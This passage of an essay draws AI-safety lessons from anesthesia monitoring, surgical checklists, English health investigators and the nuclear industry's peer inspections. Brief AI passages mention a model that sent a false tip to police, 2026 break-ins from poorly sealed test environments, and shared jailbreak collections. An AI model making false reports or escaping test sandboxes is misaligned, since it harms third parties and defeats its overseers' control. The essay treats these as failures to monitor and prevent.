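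*Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies*, a later commentary, calls the 1978 study one of a few pivotal events in making anesthesia safer. Cooper's group extended the work to four hospitals. In *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management*, Cooper, Newbower and Kitz (1984) drew on interviews with 139 people about more than 1,000 incidents. They suggested sorting incidents by what would prevent them rather than by how badly they ended. A loose hose that someone noticed in time and one that killed a patient would go in the same group, because the same fix would prevent both.

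Like pilots' reports to NASA, the interviews showed which mistakes were possible and how they came about, but not how often each one happened.

### What the insurers knew

Anesthesiologists also had a financial reason to act. *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), reports that they attracted only about 3% or 4% of medical liability claims. But their claims were the most expensive, because the patient had often died or suffered brain damage, and anesthesiologists were having trouble getting insurance. *The most feared medical specialty* (2015), on the medical blog KevinMD, recounts that very often the breathing tube had gone into the esophagus, which leads to the stomach, and nobody had noticed.

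The public was also becoming alarmed. In 1982 the American network ABC broadcast *The Deep Sleep*, a documentary whose subtitle warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists the program and the cost of insurance among the pressures that led to new safety rules.

Ellison Pierce, a senior officer of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), worked on safety instead of campaigning for laws to limit malpractice payouts, which would have made insurance cheaper without making any patient safer. In 1985 he helped found the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) to pay for research and spread its results.

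The ASA also began the Closed Claims Project, in which anesthesiologists reviewed insurers' files on claims that had been settled or decided in court. A file might contain the medical record, statements from the people involved and expert opinions. The reviewers recorded the same details from each file on a standard form. One hospital might see such a disaster once in several years and treat it as bad luck, but the reviewers could compare hundreds from across the country. By 1990 they had found that breathing problems had led to about 35% of claims, and that better monitoring could have prevented most of these.

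The files cover only cases in which patients or their families made a claim, so the project could show how accidents happened but not how many there were. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, described 14 deaths to which an anesthesia provider's mistake had contributed, only three of which had led to legal action within a year.

Questions from Harvard's own malpractice insurer led an anesthesia committee at the university to examine whether major accidents were preventable. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues published the result in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986). Harvard made the standards mandatory at its nine teaching hospitals. No such standards had existed before, and the committee expected resistance from doctors but met none.

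The same year, the ASA adopted national standards that require a qualified person to stay in the room throughout the anesthetic and to keep checking the patient's oxygen supply, breathing, circulation and temperature. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* (Islam and Auerbach) notes that no American regulation made the standards compulsory, yet virtually all anesthesiologists followed them. The profession and its insurers had brought about the change without a regulator. Anesthesiologists' annual malpractice premiums eventually fell by more than $10,000, according to Joshi (2005).

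### How a monitor buys time

Two devices became central to the new standards. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the gas that comes back from the patient. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two kinds of light differently from oxygen-poor blood, so the device can estimate how much oxygen is reaching the body.

If the anesthesiologist puts the breathing tube into the esophagus by mistake, the machine pumps oxygen into the stomach, and the chest may still seem to move. The capnograph shows the mistake within a few breaths, because carbon dioxide comes from the lungs and the stomach contains little of it. The oximeter is slower, because a patient who breathed pure oxygen beforehand has a reserve that may keep the reading normal for several minutes.

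Either alarm can come early enough for the anesthesiologist to take the tube out and try again. Without an alarm, the first sign might be blue skin or a slowed heart, when there was little time left. The monitor doesn't prevent the mistake, but it gives the team a chance to correct it before it harms the patient.

Speed matters because the patient's body and the machine depend closely on each other. APSF's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety* describes an anesthetized, paralyzed patient on a ventilator as a tightly coupled system, in which one failure quickly causes others. A collapsed lung, for example, lowers the oxygen in the blood and strains the heart.

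### One accident after the standards

Most clinicians are convinced that the monitors save lives, but this is hard to prove. Eichhorn used cases reported to the insurer to study more than a million anesthetics given at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. He found that anesthesia alone had caused 11 major accidents during surgery. In eight, the patient had not received enough oxygen or had not been properly ventilated, and he judged these preventable. Only one of the 11 accidents happened after the standards took effect in mid-1985.

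Islam and Auerbach point out that this difference was not statistically significant. If about a quarter of the anesthetics were given after the standards, one would expect roughly two to three accidents in that period even with no improvement, and chance alone would produce one or none about a fifth of the time. Training was also getting better and drugs safer, and a before-and-after study cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the monitors.

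### The famous fall in deaths

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, published the best-known evidence in its 1999 report on medical mistakes, *To Err Is Human*. The report said deaths from anesthesia had fallen from 2 in 10,000 anesthetics in the 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 to 300,000. Others quote a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. Either would be a remarkable achievement, and the report encouraged the rest of medicine to follow anesthesia's example.

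Lagasse, an anesthesiologist in New York, looked for the studies behind the claim. He found 23 published death rates for 1955 to 1992, which varied greatly depending on what the researchers had counted.

| Deaths counted | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths around the time of surgery | 1 in 5,417 | 1 in 53 |
| Deaths related to anesthesia | 1 in 85,708 | 1 in 1,388 |
| Deaths that anesthesia alone caused | 1 in 200,200 | 1 in 6,795 |
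| Preventable deaths from anesthesia | 1 in 48,748 | 1 in 1,707 |

Only one rate, from the Harvard study, was as low as 1 in 200,000. It counted a death only if the patient was relatively healthy and died during surgery, the death was reported to the insurer, and anesthesia was the sole cause. Five deaths in about a million anesthetics met these criteria. Most of those anesthetics were also given before the monitoring standards existed, so the rate is a poor measure of what the standards achieved.

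The higher figures from earlier years often came from broader counts. APSF's article on risk cites a review by Keenan and Boyan, who found 0.9 deaths per 10,000 anesthetics from cardiac arrests at their own hospital. That rate and Harvard's come from different hospitals and patients, as well as different years.

Lagasse also reported new data from two hospital networks, covering 184,472 anesthetics between 1992 and 1999. Panels of colleagues judged that an anesthesia provider's mistake had contributed to 14 deaths, or about 1 in 13,000 anesthetics. They judged the mistake to be a major factor in four of those deaths, or about 1 in 46,000 anesthetics, which is still more than four times the rate of 1 in 200,000.

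Anesthesia may have kept improving even though the death rate in Lagasse's data held steady, because surgeons had been accepting older and sicker patients. Anesthesiologists grade patients from 1, for the healthy, to 5, for those who will probably die within a day with or without the operation. In Lagasse's hospitals, one grade 1 patient in 10,809 died within two days of the procedure, compared with one grade 5 patient in 4.5. Most of these deaths had nothing to do with anesthesia.

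Australia, which has some of the best data, had a similar problem. Its official reports gave one anesthesia-related death per 79,509 anesthetics for 1997–1999 and one per 56,000 for 2000–2002, but Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Safety in Anaesthesia* rejects the conclusion that anesthesia had become more dangerous. These disputes concern the sixth condition, enough comparable experience to count. Researchers had millions of anesthetics to study but had not counted comparable deaths among comparable patients.

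The comparison with flying also needs care. APSF's *Anesthesia Safety* assumes one death in 10 million for commercial flights and one preventable death in 100,000 for anesthetics, each lasting about two hours. On those assumptions, an hour of anesthesia is about 100 times as dangerous as an hour of flying.

### A trial of 20,802 patients

A randomized trial avoids many of these problems because it assigns treatment by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In Denmark, Møller and his colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter in the operating room and during recovery.

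The oximeter clearly helped doctors detect low blood oxygen, which they diagnosed 19 times as often in the patients who had one. They gave these patients more oxygen, and 12 of them showed signs during surgery that the heart was short of blood, compared with 26 of the patients without an oximeter. But 10% of the patients with oximeters had complications afterward, compared with 9.4% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The same number of patients died in the hospital in each group.

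Many of the doctors were unmoved by this result. In a questionnaire, 18% of the anesthesiologists said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80% felt more secure using one. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, reviewed the randomized trials, found no evidence that the device improved patients' outcomes, and called its value questionable.

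The Danish trial is good evidence against a large effect on common complications, but it provides little evidence about the rare disasters that had worried the insurers. If anesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, each half of the trial would have had about one such death, so the oximeter could have prevented every one without anybody noticing. By the usual formula, researchers would need close to a million patients to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Islam and Auerbach think an adequate study may not be feasible.

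The studies make it likely that anesthesia became safer and that monitoring helped, but they do not support a precise figure such as twentyfold. The argument for monitoring depends mostly on mechanism. Insurers' files showed that patients were dying because nobody had noticed a lack of oxygen, and monitors reliably reveal it while there is still time to act. Monitors were not responsible for all of the improvement, however. Estimated American deaths from general anesthesia fell from about 5,000 a year in the 1970s to roughly half that in the 1980s, and some of that decline must have come before the monitoring standards. *The impact of “To Err Is Human” on patient safety in anesthesiology* also credits the specialty's willingness to learn from safety research outside medicine.

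### A checklist in eight hospitals, then a hundred

Hospitals hoped to repeat this success in the rest of surgery, and they borrowed a simple tool from aviation, the checklist. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm who the patient is and which operation they are doing, check whether the patient needs antibiotics, and count the sponges and instruments. They also check that a pulse oximeter is on the patient and working.

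In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a one-page checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to a rural district of Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, so the checklist seemed to have nearly halved the risk of dying after surgery. Serious complications fell from 11% to 7%.

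Ontario then told its hospitals to use surgical checklists and to report publicly how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
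|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The fall in deaths, about 60 in three months, may still have been real, but it was far smaller than the earlier study had led people to expect.

The eight hospitals had volunteered for a research project and had staff to introduce the checklist and study its use. Some also had much higher death rates than Ontario's, so they had more room to improve. Their study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the result. Ontario's hospitals self-reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a team can complete the form without stopping to talk. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a leading researcher on medical error, argued in an editorial that teams had probably not used the checklist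 fully. He thought the benefit comes from carrying out the steps on the list rather than from ticking the boxes.

This is plausible, but it makes the checklist a less dependable fix than a capnograph, whose alarm sounds even when the team is skeptical and in a hurry. A surgical team can recite a checklist without paying attention, so the result depends much more on how each hospital introduces it.

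### Harm that persists

The overall record of hospitals is discouraging too. *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) studied ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state chosen because its hospitals had been unusually active in improving safety. Reviewers searched the records of 2,341 admissions between 2002 and 2007 for signs of trouble, such as a drug used to reverse an overdose. They found 588 cases of harm, about 25 per 100 admissions, and judged nearly two thirds of them preventable. The rate did not change significantly over those six years.

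More than a decade later, *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) examined 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. In 23.6% of them, care harmed the patient at least once. Drugs caused the largest share of these harms, followed by surgery.

The two studies don't establish a trend, because they covered different states and electronic records probably made harm easier to find in 2018. The reviewers also disagreed sharply about how much harm was avoidable, and Bates and colleagues judged only about 23% of the events preventable. But if hospitals had improved as much as airlines over those years, harm should not still have been so easy to find.

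In *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), Barach and Small urged medicine to learn from near-miss reporting in other industries, and many health systems went on to collect enormous numbers of reports. Carl Macrae, who wants AI to have investigators like those who examine air crashes, thinks these health systems copied the wrong part of aviation's system. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), he argued that healthcare collects too many reports and does too little with them. Hospitals often mistake the number of reports for a measure of safety. In his view, a report is useful mainly as a prompt to investigate, and few hospitals have enough trained people to investigate properly.

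### England's health investigators

England has tried to supply those people. In 2017 the government set up a branch of investigators modeled on those in other industries. It replaced the branch in 2023 with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients without assigning blame, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026). Staff can speak to its investigators in a legally protected "safe space." HSSIB says investigators must not share what staff tell them outside the organization, and courts and regulators cannot use it in their proceedings, though the law allows some exceptions, such as evidence of a crime.

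Rosie Benneyworth, its interim chief executive, told a House of Commons committee in May 2026 that it had about 50 staff and had made 37 recommendations since its launch. She said one of these, on tears in the body's main artery, is saving 300 lives a year. She also said that hospital staff often tell her investigators things they would not tell a regulator.

Jeremy Hunt, who created the original branch as health secretary, gave the same committee a more mixed assessment. He thought some of the branch's early reports were woolly but that the safe space now worked well. In his view, the main failure was in how hospitals responded to recommendations. Airlines around the world act at once when investigators find a faulty part, he said, but a recommendation that could save as many lives in hospitals often leads to very little because they are busy. Maternity services alone, he said, had received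 about 430 recommendations from various bodies in five years.

Hunt's comparison leaves out the regulator's role. Air accident investigators also make recommendations that nobody is bound to follow. Airlines act quickly because a regulator can turn a recommendation into an airworthiness directive and ground any aircraft that does not comply. English hospitals answer to many more authorities. Benneyworth cited work by Macrae that counted 126 organizations with some regulatory influence on a single healthcare provider. Such a hospital may receive more advice than it can follow, with little indication of what to do first.

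A government review in 2025 also concluded that investigations were producing many recommendations without tangible improvements. It proposed moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates healthcare providers. Ministers put the change into a bill, arguing that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator.

Hunt and Macrae told the committee that the move would be dangerous. A surgeon who had operated while tired would have reason to keep quiet if the investigator worked for the regulator, even if the law barred the two departments from sharing what she said. A pilot would have the same reason not to report a mistake to the FAA. Macrae added that HSSIB has to be free to investigate the regulator. After an aircraft killed 11 people at Shoreham in 2015, he said, the police asked the High Court for evidence that air accident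 investigators had gathered. The court refused, because releasing it would make witnesses less willing to talk in future.

The government dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care now says the bill will preserve HSSIB's legal status. The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) places the bill at committee stage in the House of Lords in late October. Investigators have kept the independence that encourages people to speak, but the decision does not by itself make hospitals act on the findings.

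### Why anesthesia did better, and where AI fits

Anesthesiologists had several advantages over hospitals as a whole, and frontier AI shares only some of them.

| | Anesthesia | Hospitals at large | Frontier AI is closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | One small specialty | Many professions and departments | Anesthesia |
| Work | Similar steps in every operation | Different for each illness and patient | Hospitals |
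| Equipment | Much the same everywhere | Varied | Anesthesia within one company |
| Warning signs | Clear, and within minutes | Often vague or days late | Hospitals |
| Insurers | Saw the pattern and demanded action | Face many unrelated kinds of claim | Hospitals |
| Response to reports | National standards | Many recommendations, few of them enforced | Hospitals |

Frontier AI is an even smaller field than anesthesia, and a handful of companies could agree on minimum monitoring for their agents as quickly as Harvard's nine hospitals did. But those hospitals shared a medical school and an insurer, whereas AI developers compete with each other. Each developer also runs many identical copies of a model, so it can correct them faster than any hospital could correct its equipment, though its competitors' models will still be different.

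An AI agent's work is much more varied than anesthesia. An anesthesiologist must keep oxygen reaching the brain in every operation, and a monitor can measure whether it is. An AI agent may write software in the morning and fill out government forms in the afternoon, and no single reading shows that both tasks are going well. This variety largely explains the difference in warning signs. An infection may appear days after surgery, when the patient is on another ward or at home, and staff may never connect it with the operation. Similarly, Anthropic took about two months to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police.

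More alarms would not necessarily help. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of intensive care in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72% of the alarms led to no change in treatment. Staff who hear that many may stop responding. A developer that flags every unusual action by its agents could have the same problem.

Developers could still build something like a capnograph for particular failures. If an agent in a sealed test should never reach the internet, any outside connection is a clear sign that something is wrong. An automatic system could cut the connection without waiting for a person to interpret the agent's intentions. This would work less well for an agent that needs the internet for its job, because a harmful connection might look much like a legitimate one.

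Insurers are also less able to push AI developers toward safety. Anesthesia's insurers had hundreds of similar claims to learn from and could see what a bad outcome would cost. AI has produced few comparable claims so far, and the largest possible losses exceed what insurers could pay. Insurers could start by letting outside experts read their files on AI accidents, as in the Closed Claims Project, to look for causes that no single company could see.

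A developer can act on its own reports without persuading anyone else, which gives it an advantage over a hospital department. Across the industry, however, AI is closer to English healthcare, because nobody requires a company that learns of another's failure to check for the same fault. Governments that want AI investigators will also have to decide whether to put them inside a regulator, the question that divided ministers from HSSIB's defenders. Investigators inside a regulator might get their recommendations followed more often, but engineers would have more reason to withhold information from them.

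## Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American electric utilities set up an organization to inspect one another's nuclear plants. It has no legal powers and is paid for by the companies it grades, yet it is the best-known case of an industry policing its own safety with some success. People who want AI developers to make one another safer often use it as their first example.

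### A valve that stayed open

At Three Mile Island's Unit 2, a reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, pumps pushed water past the hot fuel, called the core, under so much pressure that the water could not boil. This water heated a separate supply, the feedwater, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. Early on March 28, 1979, the feedwater stopped flowing. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. With no feedwater to carry the heat away, the pressure rose.

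A relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed, and should have closed within seconds. Instead it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it without the operators' knowledge, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

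Emergency pumps started automatically and would probably have kept the fuel covered. But the operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure, and that level was rising because water was flowing toward the open valve. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half the core eventually melted.

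The containment building, a thick concrete shell around the reactor, kept most of the radioactivity in. Some radioactive gas escaped, but people living nearby received a smaller dose on average than from a chest X-ray. A federal appeals court later dismissed the claims of 2,000 people because they had not shown a dose large enough to affect their health. The reactor never ran again. The building limited the damage even though engineers had designed it without knowing which valve would stick or how the operators would misread the valve's position.

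### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, a failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio began in almost the same way. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes it in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The plant lost feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because the pressurizer seemed to be filling. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the crew closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, before it did serious harm.

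Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors. The company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, both investigated the Davis-Besse event. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions for this kind of failure. The instructions might have prevented the accident, but nobody sent them. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with the company's reactors, and Babcock & Wilcox had not told its customers.

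Word of United Airlines' near miss before the crash of TWA Flight 514 had stayed within the airline. The warning from Davis-Besse reached both the manufacturer and the regulator, the two organizations best placed to alert every other plant, but no one had the job of making sure that the operators at the next plant heard about it.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human error. It blamed the operators only partly, because their training was poor, their written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms had sounded in the first few minutes. It also found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings. It recommended that the industry set and enforce its own standards of excellence and study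 operating experience systematically. The utilities were already planning a body to do this, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December 1979.

### Hostages of each other

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. A utility with a perfectly run plant could still lose its business if another company had a meltdown, because the public and regulators might turn against every reactor in the country. Power Magazine quotes a saying that the software executive Trey Lauderdale often hears in the industry: "An accident at any plant is an accident at every plant." After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

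In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) draws on Rees to argue that their shared reputation gave the utilities a reason to police one another. He also describes how other plant owners pressed the owner of Three Mile Island to settle its lawsuit against the manufacturer after embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Companies that share a reputation therefore benefit from hiding each other's faults from the public as well as from fixing them.

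Under a 1975 law, passed before the accident, all the utilities have to contribute if one company's accident costs more than its own insurance covers. Trout points out that they would pay only after a disaster, and that they created no serious system for checking each other until after Three Mile Island. He hopes AI developers will act sooner, though the nuclear case gives little evidence that an industry will.

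### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team usually stays for two weeks, watches people work and compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. Many of its members run similar equipment at other companies. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has a staff of 300 and about 60 more people on loan from the industry. Those on loan eventually take what they have learned back to their own plants.

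After an inspection, INPO grades the plant. Its head presents the grades at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, and INPO does not publish them. An executive whose plant has done badly hears this in front of his peers, whose opinion probably matters most to him and who could all suffer if he does nothing. INPO also accredits the programs that train plant staff. It collects reports of failures from every plant and sends out the important ones, and its inspectors check whether the plants acted on them. A warning like the one from Davis-Besse could now reach every control room.

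Insurance gives INPO another means of persuasion besides peer pressure. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set their premiums, according to Trout. An ordinary commercial insurer was already covering nuclear operators' liability when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout suspects a mutual does better because its customers are also its owners, so they lose money when one of them is careless.

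The NRC backs INPO's peer pressure with its power to take away a plant's license. INPO used that power at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC closed in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had complained about the plant for years with little effect. It then told the NRC of its poor opinion of the management, and the company's top two executives lost their jobs. So the most famous case of peer pressure succeeded only when INPO brought in the regulator.

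### Fewer shutdowns

In 2010 INPO's chief executive told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical American reactor had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, but by 2010 usually had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Plants' output had also risen from 63% to 91% of their maximum. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

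Other factors could also have contributed to the improvement over the same period. The NRC ordered many improvements after the accident. Many reactors were new in 1980, and operators were still learning their quirks. The companies had a financial motive, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. No comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

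Unplanned shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety. They often mean that something has gone wrong, but an automatic shutdown also shows that a safety system worked. A plant could have fewer of them because it had better pumps, or because its engineers made the triggers less sensitive.

Meltdowns would be a better measure, but there have been too few to show a trend. By a rough tally, American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for more than 4,500 since, with no further meltdown. This leaves out an experimental reactor near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966. If the risk had never changed and exactly one meltdown was bound to happen, it would still have had about one chance in ten of falling in the early period. The record since 1979 is therefore encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of improved safety than its length suggests.

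In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure at that spot. If it had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its cooling water, as at Three Mile Island. The acid had been eating the steel for years, while both INPO's teams and NRC inspectors visited the plant. The NRC had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner put it off for several weeks. The owner later admitted that its employees had misled the agency about the condition of the lid.

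Peer inspection should be good at catching this kind of failure, because engineers knew about boric acid and the rust was visible. Inspectors depend heavily on what a plant's staff show them, though, and two weeks is a short time to find what its managers have stopped noticing. The rest of the industry still improved, but the episode shows that good inspectors and a strong regulator can both miss the same fault.

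The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, made nuclear operators in other countries see that an accident at someone else's plant could harm them too. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges similar visits across borders. It has to rely more on persuasion than a national body does, because its members answer to national regulators of very different strength. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when three of its reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

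### What AI developers do together now

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading developers founded in 2023, is the nearest thing AI has to INPO. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew lessons for the forum from nuclear power and aviation, and argued that voluntary bodies can use the companies' expertise without burdening them too much.

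The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and worrying new capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and information about security flaws. Outsiders cannot easily check how much this achieves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI safety, found it unclear exactly how the agreement is used.

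| What INPO has | What frontier AI has in the United States |
|---|---|
| Teams from other companies inspect every plant | No regular inspections by other developers |
| Chief executives hear each other's grades | No common grades |
| Accredited training for operators | A plan to certify outside auditors |
| A shared insurer that requires membership | No equivalent |
| A regulator that can close a plant | No federal license to lose |

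Developers have tried something like a peer inspection once. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Each found weaknesses in the other's work, which suggests that rivals can criticize one another usefully. But the tests covered models already on sale, so they could not have revealed a badly sealed test environment or a log that nobody was reading, both among the faults behind the break-ins of 2026.

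### A new authority, with nobody above it

Several company leaders proposed stronger oversight in 2026. According to Lawfare, Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the FAA as a model, Sam Altman of OpenAI something closer to nuclear governance, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every American brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA, which writes rules for its members and can fine them or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has the final say over those rules.

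By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, but the plan did not specify how it would enforce them (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that idea stalled inside the Trump administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised the president against it. Li Jia, writing for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, writes that Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

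At the end of September, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the pledge as a continuation of self-regulation. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that such an accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight, and INPO's history supports this. The new authority, as planned, would lack both the kind of overseeing agency that FINRA has and the kind of licensing regulator that INPO could call on at Peach Bottom.

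*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that Congress create a supervising agency, require the largest developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, and let the Forum write binding rules, subject to the agency's approval. A developer that released a model without the required tests could face fines or have to withdraw it. Thomas thinks the Forum would update rules faster than Congress could and would use knowledge that only insiders have. He accepts that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members would need independent directors and protection for whistleblowers.

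INPO's method would also be harder to apply to AI because an AI body would have few members. A utility executive with a bad grade faced dozens of peers, but an AI executive would face only a handful, all expecting their own grades soon. They might grade each other leniently, or grade a rival harshly to damage it. INPO reduces this danger by having permanent staff lead its work, and an AI body would need to do the same.

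### Competitors with secrets

For much of INPO's history, most American utilities had a local monopoly. A family in Ohio could not switch to a Pennsylvania company whose reactors had a better record, so the Ohio utility gave up no competitive advantage by explaining to other utilities how it maintained its valves. Nuclear plants are also similar enough that an operator can understand most of what is going on in another plant's control room.

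AI developers compete for the same customers, and a description of how one of them trains its models could be worth billions of dollars to another. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety commitment for new models in 2026, saying it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports that Altman and Hassabis agreed in September with Amodei's call for slower development. If each company would prefer to be careful as long as the others are, an inspector who can confirm that the others are being careful is valuable.

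American antitrust law limits what AI companies can agree to. Warning a competitor about a security flaw is fairly safe, but an agreement to delay new products could look like a conspiracy against customers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. FINRA avoids this problem because Congress wrote its structure into law, and an AI body would probably need similar protection before it could tell companies to delay their products.

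It is less clear whether one AI developer's accident would hurt the others. When Boeing had a run of mishaps in 2024, Airbus's shares rose, and an AI company might likewise gain customers after a competitor's accident. A large enough accident could turn the public against all AI developers, and Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects the worst ones to do so. But a developer that hopes to gain from its rivals' small failures has little reason to help prevent them, and small failures are the safest ones for an industry to learn from.

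Trout adds that even when every developer means well, the chance that one of them releases a dangerous model grows with the number deciding independently. Suppose that five developers each have a dangerous model, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases its model is about 41%, and with ten developers it is about 65%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning suggests that it would help to let the other developers look at the evidence before a release. It also suggests that a body that leaves out some capable developers protects people much less than its list of members might suggest.

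New firms with new reactor designs are entering the nuclear industry, and their response to INPO will help show how far its success depended on the companies involved. E&E News reports that some of them doubt they need such close cooperation, at least so early. These firms resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do, since they are young, compete for investors and have designs to protect. If INPO cannot persuade them to cooperate, even with its record and an insurer behind it, a voluntary AI body will struggle to persuade AI developers.

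Developers could still begin with inspections that expose few secrets. A visiting engineer could try to break out of a competitor's test environment, check that its logs are complete and ask how quickly someone reads the alarms, without learning how the company trained the model. The inspectors could then check whether each company had fixed the faults others had reported. If a developer ignored the inspectors, however, they could not do what INPO did at Peach Bottom, because no American regulator has the power to shut the developer down.

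## The 2025 Washington collision and the limits of learning from accidents

On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest U.S. air accident since November 2001. When crashes are this rare, investigators must rely more on near misses to learn what is unsafe. The Washington collision is a hard test of that approach because official records already listed thousands of close passes between helicopters and airliners at the same airport.

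### What happens when a system becomes very safe

In 2001, René Amalberti, a French physician who studies human error, argued that the nature of accidents changes as a system nears what he called ultra-safe, meaning fewer than about one disastrous accident in ten million operations.

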